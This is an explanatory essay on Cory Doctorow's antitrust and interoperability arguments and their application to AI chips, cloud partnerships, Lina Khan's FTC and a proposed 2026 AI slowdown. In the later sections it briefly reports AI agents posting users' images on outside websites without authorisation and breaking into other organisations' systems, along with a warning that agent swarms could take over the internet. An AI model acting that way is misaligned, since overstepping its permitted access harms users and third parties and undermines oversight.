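# Cory Doctorow's Pluralistic on monopoly, antitrust and interoperability in the AI industry

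## Doctorow's account of tech monopoly and adversarial interoperability

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction novelist, journalist and digital-rights activist. He worked for many years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, and publishes Pluralistic, a newsletter without advertising or tracking. His book *The Internet Con: How to Seize the Means of Computation* was published in September 2023. In an Associated Press review, *Novelist and Blogger Cory Doctorow Pens a Manual for Destroying Big Tech*, Bajak called it a breezy 173-page manifesto for people who want to destroy the large technology companies. Doctorow attributes those companies' power to governments no longer enforcing the rules against mergers and monopolies, and to newer rules that made it dangerous for rivals to build products that plug into a dominant company's product. Most of his program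 is aimed at restoring interoperability, the ability of one product or service to work with another.

### How the companies grew

Doctorow starts with Robert Bork, a legal scholar and former solicitor general under Richard Nixon, who published *The Antitrust Paradox* in 1978. Bork belonged to the Chicago School, a movement of economists and lawyers who trusted markets to correct most monopolies on their own. He held that enforcers should act only when a company harms consumers through higher prices or worse quality, which is known as the consumer welfare standard. Pluralistic's *Obama's turncoat antitrust enforcer is angry about the Google breakup* (2023) retells his argument that a company that wins its market has shown it is efficient, and that if it then overcharges, its profits attract new rivals who undercut it, so harmful monopolies rarely last. Bork also said that Congress had always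 meant the antitrust statutes to be read this way.

Doctorow rejects both halves of Bork's argument. He says a monopolist can use its position to keep new rivals out. On Congress, he quotes Senator John Sherman, who told his colleagues that a nation unwilling to endure a king in politics should not endure one over production and trade. Judges nevertheless adopted Bork's reading, which Doctorow attributes largely to the Manne seminars, economics courses for federal judges. By his count, 40% of federal judges attended them.

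Kolhatkar's account in The New Yorker supports Doctorow's timing. It describes a merger boom among airlines, energy companies, drug makers and media groups in the decade after Bork's book, when regulators generally approved any deal that could plausibly leave prices unchanged. Bork's standard does have an advantage that Doctorow's polemic passes over, because courts can measure prices far more easily than power. Companies can also have good reasons to combine several businesses. The economist Thomas Hazlett told a Senate committee that firms integrate vertically, making their own inputs or running their own distribution, even where nobody has a monopoly and efficiency is the obvious result.

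Once regulators let mergers through, companies could buy competitors instead of beating them. Doctorow's main example in *Tech Monopolies and the Insufficient Necessity of Interoperability* (July 2021) is Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg had written to his finance chief that younger users were leaving Facebook for Instagram, and Doctorow reads the acquisition as a way to keep users who had already chosen to leave.

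The next step is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the regulator that is supposed to oversee it. Doctorow told Konrad Bleyer-Simon in an interview for the Green European Journal that the mergers came first and capture followed, because five companies can easily agree on what to tell the European Commission and 400 cannot. Pluralistic's *Beyond Revolving Doors and Against Regulatory Nihilism* (2022) applies this argument to net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to drop the rule under its chairman Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer, 1.6 million people wrote in to defend it. A second round brought 22 million comments, including a million identical ones from addresses at a pornography site and millions more in the names of dead people. New York's attorney general later traced the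 fakes to firms that the telecoms industry had hired. In Doctorow's view, the industry could do this because the providers were few enough to take a single position, they had monopoly profits to spend on it, and the FCC lacked the staff to check what they told it.

Doctorow's own column mentions Pai's predecessor, Tom Wheeler, a former cable lobbyist who adopted net neutrality even though he faced the same concentrated industry. This complicates Doctorow's argument, since concentration evidently makes regulatory capture more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

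In *Capital formation*, a Pluralistic post of August 14, Doctorow (2026) draws on this account to make both a pro-market and an anti-market argument for competition. The pro-market argument is that companies improve their products and lower their prices because they fear losing customers and workers. The anti-market argument is that people who expect greed to make companies cheat, and who rely on law to restrain them, also need competition, because an industry of a few giants has both the spare cash and the unity to capture its regulators. The second argument is less familiar and more central to his politics, but it is also easier to overstate. Car dealers and taxi owners number in the thousands and have still won many protective laws, so a crowded industry does not guarantee an honest regulator.

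### Why users stay

Mergers explain how a company gets big, and Doctorow uses two ideas from economics to explain why people who dislike its product keep using it. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Nobody would want to be Facebook's only member, and each new iPhone app gives people a reason to buy an iPhone, which gives developers a reason to write another app. Switching costs are everything a user gives up by leaving one product for another. Economists who study digital markets talk mostly about network effects, but Doctorow thinks switching costs matter more because they keep people using a product after network effects have drawn them in.

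A Facebook user who finds a service she likes better will lose touch with the friends who remain if she leaves alone. Each of those friends faces the same choice, partly because she is still there. All of them might be happier elsewhere, but nobody moves first. Doctorow, talking to Bleyer-Simon about X, called this situation "mutual hostage-taking".

A telephone customer who moves from T-Mobile to Verizon, by contrast, keeps her number and can call everyone she could call before. Telephones have a network effect at least as strong as Facebook's, but it belongs to the whole system of connected carriers, so no single carrier can use it to hold her. Facebook could exchange messages with other services in the same way, but chooses not to. A user who leaves Facebook loses the network effect, and that loss is a switching cost only because the company keeps its network closed. Network effects and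 switching costs are therefore less separate than Doctorow's ranking suggests. This refines his point and explains why he expects interoperability to work on both at once.

Facebook itself once benefited from interoperability. Doctorow told Bleyer-Simon that when Facebook was the newcomer and MySpace the incumbent, Facebook gave users a tool that logged in to MySpace for them, collected their waiting messages, put them in their Facebook inbox and sent their replies back to MySpace. This let people switch to Facebook without waiting for their friends to do the same.

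Doctorow also thinks companies create switching costs on purpose, because users with more to lose will put up with worse treatment. An earlier Pluralistic post cites Amazon Prime, the audiobooks that customers lose if they quit Audible, and the playlists that Spotify promotes because rivals can offer the same albums but not the same playlists.

### Cooperative, mandated and adversarial interoperability

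Interoperability covers arrangements with very different politics. In cooperative interoperability, the maker invites others to make compatible products, for example by adopting a standard such as Bluetooth, but can later withdraw the invitation. Doctorow (2021) points out in *Competitive compatibility* that a manufacturer can program a device to refuse a competitor's headphones even when they follow the standard, and can change what the device accepts from one day to the next.

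An interoperability mandate legally requires a company to let rivals' products connect, rather than leaving it to invite them. Massachusetts voters passed one in 2012 that required car makers to give independent mechanics the data needed to read a car's diagnostic signals. The car makers moved that data from the car's wired network to its wireless one, which the law exempted. Voters closed the gap with a second ballot measure eight years later, but by then many independent mechanics had sold their businesses or gone to work for authorized service centers.

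Adversarial interoperability, which Doctorow also calls competitive compatibility, means making a product work with an existing one without the maker's permission. A competitor can do this by reverse engineering the existing product, scraping data from web pages, or running software that logs in as the user. Examples include generic printer ink, the MySpace tool, and Apple's Pages, which opens Microsoft Word files. Doctorow wants adversarial interoperability to back up the mandates. If someone had been free to sell Massachusetts mechanics a cheap gadget that read the wireless signals, the car makers would have gained little by moving the data. In an essay adapted from the book, he compares the combination to two-part epoxy, in which the mandate is strong but brittle and adversarial interoperability is flexible but needs constant upkeep.

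### The universal computer and the law on digital locks

Doctorow draws on computer science to explain why this should work better in technology than in other industries. Every general-purpose computer is universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can run any valid program that any other computer can run, if necessary by simulating the other machine. He writes that a Reagan-era Apple II Plus could run the programs on his laptop, though perhaps not before the end of the universe.

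Doctorow contrasts software with the Australian railways, whose builders laid tracks of different widths in the nineteenth century. Pluralistic's *Tech trustbusting's moment has arrived* (2021) recounts that engineers tried hundreds of designs for adjustable railcars, that none caught on, and that the country is now relaying thousands of kilometers of track. (Spain has run gauge-changing trains since the late 1960s, so railways differ from software more in the cost of adapting than in whether it can be done.) Two incompatible pieces of software need only a translation program, which someone writes once and everyone can copy for free. Doctorow concludes that one programmer can remove any restriction another puts into a product, whether it is a lock against generic ink, a ban on outside app stores or a dozen extra advertisements before a video.

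The theory doesn't fully support Doctorow's inference, because it covers only what a machine can compute. It doesn't give anyone a missing encryption key or access to data on another company's servers. His inference is nearly right for a printer on the customer's desk. With an online service, the rival has to get in, usually with the user's own password, and keep getting in after the company notices. Doctorow makes the practical argument that the company must defend itself without a single mistake and without shutting out real users, while the newcomer needs to find only one flaw.

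Doctorow thinks the technical obstacles can be overcome, so he blames the law, above all Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA 1201), an anticircumvention law that restricts bypassing digital locks. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains two main bans. The first is on bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the second is on making or selling tools designed mainly for doing so. Software counts as a copyrighted work, and almost every product now contains software. A manufacturer can therefore lock the software in a printer or a tractor, and a competitor who wants to change how the machine behaves has to break the lock first. Doctorow calls the result "felony contempt of business model". Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt certain users from the first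 ban, but not from the second, so even if a farmer is allowed to unlock a tractor, selling the farmer a tool to do it remains illegal.

Doctorow usually gives the penalty as five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense. Those are the maximums, and they rise to ten years and $1 million for later offenses. The criminal provision in Justia's *Criminal offenses and penalties* (2021) applies only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. It therefore doesn't cover hobbyists, but it could easily cover a start-up selling a compatible product, which is the kind of case Doctorow has in mind.

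Doctorow goes further than the statute when he writes that it makes adversarial interoperability a felony. Subsection 1201(f) lets a lawful user of a program bypass a lock to make an independently created program work with it, provided this infringes no copyright. Courts have also set limits, including in a case about printers, one of his standard examples. The printer maker Lexmark sued Static Control, whose chips let other companies' toner cartridges work in Lexmark machines. Because toner has no copyright, Lexmark pointed to the 55-byte program in its own lock-out chip, as EFF recounts. Lexmark lost in 2004, when the appeals court ruled that companies like it cannot use the DMCA to keep compatible cartridges off the market, a decision EFF celebrated in *Big Win in Printer Cartridge Case*. Another appeals court cleared the maker of a universal garage-door opener the same year, according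 to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*.

Doctorow's argument still works as a claim about risk. He writes in *Capital formation* that the safety valves in anticircumvention laws only looked like protection against abuse, and the history of Section 1201(f) gives him some support. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, the Copyright Office asserted in its Section 1201 rulemakings that the subsection did not let consumers bypass a lock to make two programs work together, and later corrected that assertion. Investors have reason to hesitate over a legal defense that the responsible agency misread. Doctorow thinks American founders reached the same conclusion, so they stopped trying to displace the tech giants and built companies for them to buy.

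Doctorow (2021) says the US Trade Representative spread such laws to the European Union in 2001, Canada in 2012 and Mexico in 2020. In 2026 he wrote that American negotiators had spent 25 years making them a condition of free trade, and that nearly every country now had one.

### How much interoperability can do

Some critics doubt that the turnover of dominant tech companies has stopped. The Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, notes that BlackBerry, Palm, Motorola and Nokia once seemed to dominate the mobile phone market, and concludes that antitrust should be a last resort. Doctorow agrees that giants used to fall, but he attributes this to adversarial interoperability and antitrust enforcement. In a 2021 talk reported by LWN, he said that years of litigation had left Microsoft too "terrorized" to crush the young Google. His explanation fits some cases better than others,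 since the iPhone beat Nokia without interoperating with Nokia's phones.

In *Interoperability Won’t Save Us. But It Might Help*, a review of *The Internet Con* in the magazine Blood Knife, Kurt Schiller accepts much of Doctorow's history but doubts his remedy. He argues that most people, unlike Doctorow, will not look for alternatives. When Twitter still allowed outside apps, as few as 1.1% of its users had one. Schiller attributes Google's 91% share of the search market to habit and convenience, since trying another search engine is easy. After Microsoft opened its Office file formats, the main beneficiary was Google, which took more than half of the office software market.

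These examples are not equally strong evidence. People who use an outside Twitter app are still using Twitter, so the 1.1% is weak evidence of how many would leave if they could take their contacts along. In the Office case, a rival took half of a monopolist's market, as Doctorow predicts, but the rival was another giant, so the case supports him only in part. Search is the hardest example for him to explain. Searchers give up almost nothing by typing the query somewhere else, and nearly all of them stay, so low switching costs cannot be enough to make a market competitive.

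The librarian Tim Ribaric (2024), in *Doctorow's The Internet Con*, praises the book's main argument but thinks its chapters on harassment and privacy are the least developed. This gap matters because the access that lets a competitor fetch a user's messages may also let a thief steal them. To address this risk, Doctorow elsewhere proposes a national privacy law that individuals could enforce in court against both large companies and new competitors.

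Schiller and Doctorow are closer on the largest point than the review's title implies. Schiller calls his disagreement one of degree, and Doctorow had conceded in 2021, two years before the book, that interoperability is "necessary but insufficient". He wrote then that the real answer to concentrated markets is to de-concentrate them, through breakups among other means. But breakups are slow and the public did not yet see monopoly as a great evil, so he proposed to start where a win was within reach and build support for the next one. That plan requires a first win big enough for ordinary users to notice, and Schiller doubts it would be.

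## Concentration in chips, cloud and AI models, and his support for Lina Khan's FTC

The AI industry grew out of the concentrated technology industry that Doctorow describes, and much of it belongs to the same companies. Specialized chips do the enormous number of calculations that AI requires. Cloud companies fill data centers with these chips and rent them out. Frontier AI companies train models on the chips, then sell access to the models through chatbots and other software.

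### Chips, cloud and models

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. The investment bank Mizuho estimated in 2024 that it held between 70% and 95% of sales. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia counted four million developers using it by May 2023. A developer who wants to switch to another company's chips has to rewrite the code that directly controls the chips. That rewriting is a switching cost, a term Doctorow applies to Facebook. CUDA also creates a network effect, since every program written for it makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer.

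Intel and OpenAI have released alternatives to CUDA. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips, but in January 2025 customers could only rent those chips through the companies' clouds. A developer who left Nvidia for Amazon's Trainium chips would therefore depend on Amazon for both the chip and the data center.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also lead in cloud computing, with a combined share of more than two-thirds, according to The Nation (2025). Few newcomers could afford to match them. Microsoft spent $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. Customers may also stay for reasons other than quality. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey in which US technology leaders said they chose Microsoft's Azure mainly to avoid fees. Because Microsoft also sells widely used business software, it can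 charge customers more to run that software on a rival's cloud. Survey answers are weaker evidence than customers' bills would be, but the complaint matches Doctorow's claim that companies create switching costs on purpose.

There is more competition among frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have strong models, and users can switch between chatbots easily. But starting a new frontier company is hard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that training a model cost close to $1 billion, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At least one company in the FTC study believed that only a small number of developers could surpass the best models of the day. Counting companies also overstates the number of independent competitors, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft each make chips and models and run a cloud.

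### Doctorow on "open" AI

Doctorow discussed this dependence on computing power in a Pluralistic post of August 18, 2023, *"Open" "AI" isn't*, which responded to a new working paper. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that people used "open" and "open source" in confusing and varied ways when talking about AI, often as marketing more than as technical description. Doctorow calls the practice "openwashing".

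Meta's Llama 2, released the month before, was his main example. It was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters (weights) and run it. Meta called it open source. Doctorow objected that Meta published no detailed account of the training data and wrote its own license, which did not meet any widely accepted definition of open source.

His larger complaint is that large companies decide how their systems work. The free software movement wanted people to control what their own computers do. Its offshoot, open source, kept the published code but promoted it as a way to make better and cheaper software. Doctorow sums up the result as "freedom for them, openness for us", meaning that everyone else may look inside these companies' systems and suggest improvements, but not choose how they work.

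Doctorow argues that even complete publication would not have let a start-up compete with Meta, because training a comparable model takes a data center worth billions of dollars. The start-up has to rent computing power from a tech giant and ends up making something that adds to the giant's products instead of replacing them. He accepts that the need for so much computing is a technical fact and not the industry's fault, but he objects to companies telling lawmakers that openness will "democratize" AI when they know it won't.

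He finds a less obvious dependence in programming tools. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow are open source by anyone's definition, but he says their sponsors tune them to their own systems, so programmers who master them become experts in adding value to those systems. The tech giants can also benefit from volunteers' work. After an earlier Llama model leaked, an internal Google memo called Meta the one clear winner, since most open-source developers were building on its design and Meta could put their improvements into its own products.

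Widder, Whittaker and West later published the working paper in *Nature* as *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). In that version, they wrote that claims of openness often draw scrutiny away from the industry's concentration. They also noted that some powerful groups present open AI as good for innovation and democracy in their lobbying, while others present it as a danger.

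Doctorow's argument is strong for anyone who wants to train a frontier model, but weaker for someone who only wants to use a good one. A business that has downloaded an open model's weights can run them on its own machines or move them between clouds, which it can't do with a closed model that only the maker offers. The business still needs chips, but it can choose who supplies them, and the model's maker can't take back the copy.

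The tools are also a less convincing example than he suggests. Meta did not sell cloud computing in 2023, and it had transferred PyTorch to a foundation in 2022. PyTorch runs on several makers' chips, so it may do more to weaken Nvidia's position than to strengthen Meta's. The post never mentions Nvidia or CUDA, although CUDA would have been a better example of programmers being locked in by their own expertise.

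### Why he admires Lina Khan

If a few companies own the computers, publishing more code will do little to weaken them. Doctorow looks to antitrust enforcers instead, and holds up Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, as a model. "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", the article that made her known as a law student, rejected Bork's consumer welfare standard and played on the title of his book.

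Doctorow admires Lina Khan for finding powers the FTC already had and using them. Doctorow (2025), in *Mike Lee and Jim Jordan want to kill the law*, calls Section 5 of the FTC Act a "century-old Swiss Army Knife" for fighting corruption. The section bans unfair methods of competition and, since 1938, unfair or deceptive practices toward consumers. Under Khan, the FTC said in a policy statement that Section 5 lets it act against unfair conduct that breaks neither the Sherman Act nor the Clayton Act, the two main antitrust laws.

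In Pluralistic, Doctorow puts a lot of weight on who runs an agency. Congress gave the Department of Transportation a power copied from the FTC Act, but Pete Buttigieg, President Biden's transportation secretary, refused to use it. Then Khan's chief of staff moved to the department, which in Doctorow's telling became a "powerhouse regulator" under the same law and went after scams in air and rail travel. The Nation (2023) similarly praised Khan for reclaiming existing powers to propose rules that could raise workers' wages by hundreds of billions of dollars.

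Khan's broad reading of Section 5 has support outside her camp. Thayer (2024), in *If You're Worried About Lina Khan*, judged it from a textualist perspective, which starts from the words of the statute, and called it a fair reading of Supreme Court precedent. In a case about a federation of dentists, for instance, the Court held that "unfairness" includes more than violations of the antitrust laws.

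Khan had a weaker legal basis for writing rules that bind the whole economy than for suing individual companies over unfair practices. *Against Antitrust Regulation* argues from the history of the 1914 act that Congress did not give the FTC power to write such rules. The House considered giving it power to make substantive rules and rejected the idea, and the Senate never proposed it. The only remaining basis is a line in Section 6(g) about regulations for carrying out the act. In August 2024 a federal court in Texas took the same view and struck down Khan's ban on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor. Noncompete clauses are among Doctorow's examples of what Section 5 is for. The FTC could still challenge them company by company, but the court held that it lacked the general rule-making power Khan had relied on.

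### What her FTC did about AI

The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the British company Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to competing companies, including Nvidia's rivals. The FTC argued that Nvidia would gain the means and the motive to hold those rivals back, and would see confidential information they shared with Arm. British and European regulators were also investigating, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The case is still a good example of what Doctorow wants from enforcers, because it kept Nvidia from owning an important supplier before the AI boom began.

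Khan's second major step came in January 2024, when the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The staff report of January 2025 collected these publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Invested by the cloud company | Cloud spending promised by the AI developer |
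|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The two columns are linked because the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. FTC staff called this "circular spending". The cloud companies were making part of their investment in the form of computing time, and some of their money came back as sales. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it risked little, since it could resell the data-center capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. That document gives some support to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, which argues that large technology companies have arranged the AI market so that they gain whatever happens. It shows that at least one investor had planned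 for a developer's failure and expected to get its costs back.

The cloud companies also received equity in the developers, a share of their revenue and, to varying degrees, a say in their decisions. Google and Amazon reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own before offering it through its partner's cloud. In return, the developers got large amounts of discounted computing power, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

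The investors also received information from their partners. One cloud company saw weekly data on its partner's revenue. One planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models, a technique called distillation. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

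Staff identified several ways this might harm competition. Cloud companies could favor their partners when chips were scarce. In 2023 one of them wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Cloud companies could also use what they learned from a partner to compete with it, and the partnerships could make it harder for developers to leave. Moving between clouds was slow even for a willing customer. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

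The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and it stated that judging the effect on competition was beyond its scope. It covered only three partnerships and relied mostly on documents from the companies involved, and many details had to be blacked out before publication. Khan went further in the FTC press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

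Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He had a point that a quick study of five companies could prove little. The report's descriptions of the contracts do not have this problem and are more valuable.

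Later deals suggest that the developers were less trapped than staff feared. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, which had backed Anthropic, and Anthropic announced that it would buy $30 billion from Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI. But both were still buying from the same three large cloud companies, and that dependence is closer to Doctorow's worry about who owns the computers.

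### The case against her record

Khan's critics point first to her losses in court. In 2023 judges refused to block Meta's purchase of Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app, and Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard. The FTC's case over Facebook's purchase of Instagram, Doctorow's main example of a harmful merger, failed in November 2025. Khan had inherited that case, and her staff rewrote the complaint after a judge dismissed the first version. Her victories included a December 2024 ruling against the merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons. Counting only verdicts leaves out deals that companies abandoned once the FTC sued, such as Nvidia's planned purchase of Arm.

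Other critics thought Khan damaged a well-run agency. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* describes the earlier FTC as a referee with support from both parties. It was the only one of about 40 competition agencies in an international ranking to receive five stars every year from 2001, a streak that ended under Biden. High marks from those years would hardly impress Doctorow, who writes in *Millionaire on billionaire violence* that antitrust enforcement spent 40 years in a "billionaire-induced coma". The ranking can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about what the agency is for.

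The best argument against Khan's suspicion of the AI partnerships is that they created competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars for computing before they had much revenue, and the cloud companies supplied it. Both then built products that compete with those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Ferguson wrote in his statement that AI might be the most serious challenge to the tech giants since they became dominant. The FTC report acknowledged that a partnership can be better for competition than a merger. By the time it appeared, Britain's competition authority had closed its investigations of both Anthropic partnerships.

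This argument explains why banning such investments outright would have been a mistake, but not why the investor also needed exclusive rights or a weekly look at its partner's revenue. Staff could not tell whether the developers would have found the same money and computing power without those conditions, which an enforcer would need to know. Ferguson also saw the danger, and wrote that the FTC had to make sure the giants did not control AI innovators in order to blunt the threat those innovators posed.

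### Enforcement since 2025

President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That August, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman still considered the significance of the partnerships report uncertain under the new administration. The two federal antitrust agencies had already divided responsibility for the AI industry in 2024. The Justice Department, where Jonathan Kanter led the Antitrust Division, took Nvidia, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. The Justice Department's search case against Google, which also began before the change of administration, led to a 2025 remedy that covers Google's AI products.

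The FTC's big AI inquiry of 2026 is about consumer protection. In *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, Deutscher (2026) wrote on September 30 that the agency planned to examine whether AI companies had used unfair or deceptive practices, and probably whether rogue AI agents had harmed consumers. OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times. The FTC was drafting formal demands for information. Section 5 covers unfair and deceptive practices, so Ferguson's agency is using the tool Doctorow praises, though not to address concentration.

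Ferguson has also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Khan does not expect much from the FTC's inquiry into AI labs. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the inquiry became public one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House. In an October 4 interview (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026), Khan said reports of investigations by this administration deserved "a huge grain of salt" and might serve to keep political leverage over the companies. She offered this as her best guess. The FTC has confirmed that the inquiry exists.

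She also called self-regulation by large technology companies a proven failure. In her view, laws on product liability, consumer protection, computer security and public nuisance already apply to AI companies whose agents break into other organizations' systems, and enforcers have no reason to wait for new ones. She does want new legislation, and ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her telling Congress to act as it had on railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

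One of Khan's examples involves the FTC's oldest powers. Wright (2026) reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan* that a 1934 Supreme Court decision had outlawed the kind of "race to the bottom" that people now fear in AI. The description fits *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, in which a company sold candy to children through a form of lottery. Competitors who disapproved had to copy the scheme or lose sales, and the Court held that the FTC could treat it as an unfair method of competition. By the same reasoning, an AI company that cut back on safety work to release its models sooner, and so pushed more careful rivals to do the same, might already be violating Section 5.

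## His argument that an AI slowdown would protect AI companies from competition

In September 2026 the leaders of rival AI companies called for their industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models more gradually so that safety work could keep up. Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

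Four days later Doctorow offered a different explanation. The companies want a truce, Doctorow (2026) argued in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, and fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could persuade the government to approve one. His argument has five premises:

1. AI companies lose money on every new customer and every use, and lose more with each generation of models.
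2. Even if they fixed that, customers can move between chatbots almost for free. A company that stopped training better models would lose its customers to one that continued, so none of them can stop spending.
3. The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but that would break antitrust law.
4. An agreement would also leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models, which are only four months behind the best American ones.
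5. A government that accepted the danger of superintelligence would have to excuse the agreement, and might ban the Chinese models too.

Doctorow calls the endless spending a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The companies describe their models as a finished railroad that will now earn money. He replies that a rival will always open a faster line beside it.

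Doctorow's case depends mainly on low switching costs. The claim about losses isn't essential to it, because he later grants, for the sake of argument, that each sale will soon be profitable.

### Profits and losses

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That means it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. But that spending includes research and training as well as the cost of answering users, so the figures can't confirm Doctorow's claim that OpenAI loses money on a typical use. They fit equally well with the industry's account, in which usage pays for itself and the proceeds go to training.

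Doctorow also accuses the companies of faking their finances. In October, Axios gave a milder reason for distrust, which involved a disputed way of counting sales but not fraud. It reported that OpenAI's widely quoted annual revenue figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, and that the figure was about $50 billion without that adjustment. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison with Anthropic's revenue.

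Anthropic fits Doctorow's argument less well. Even Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of Amodei's proposal, credited the company with two profitable quarters in a row. Doctorow objects that such claims use a definition of profit outside generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and now has to publish audited accounts under those rules, which should make the dispute easier to settle. The sale raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, so Anthropic doesn't need a slowdown to survive the next year.

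Anthropic may have another reason to want a slowdown. Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Doctorow could have made a stronger case from Anthropic's success than from its supposed losses.

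### How easily customers can leave

Doctorow's main evidence on switching is his claim that "all of OpenAI's best customers" moved to Claude almost overnight after a major update. He linked to a Business Insider story about a start-up founder who had switched. Two days later, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), a column making the same argument, changed "all" to "scores". The smaller claim is easier to believe, since OpenAI's revenue could hardly have nearly tripled in a year if all its best customers had left.

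His other evidence comes from the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, where he asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. They all said they could switch suppliers with a click. These makers buy access to a model and build their own product on top, so their customers may never notice the change. The premise looks sound for buyers like them.

The pace of new releases also supports his argument. On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it matched two of Anthropic's Claude models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. A company that stopped improving its models in such a market would soon have trouble charging for them.

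Personal agents may make it harder to switch AI companies. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened its Dots agents on December 2 to customers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts its user connects. Meta has a competing agent, Muse, and Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in six weeks. Someone who leaves an agent like this has to connect their accounts to a new one and teach it their habits again. It's too early to tell how many people this will keep from switching, but it takes more work than opening a different chatbot in another tab.

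Doctorow's theory predicts that companies will try to raise switching costs. He gave the September post the subtitle "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition". If agents do tie users to one company, the companies will have less need for a truce, and his complaint about Facebook will describe them better than his argument about a slowdown.

### Whether the companies could agree to slow down

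Doctorow is right that a plain agreement to stop competing would be illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. Companies can still set technical safety standards together, and judges weigh such cooperation case by case under the rule of reason. An agreement to test models in the same way is much easier to defend than one to delay their release.

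AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The report came nine days after Amodei's essay. Public statements supporting the same idea don't prove that the companies made an agreement.

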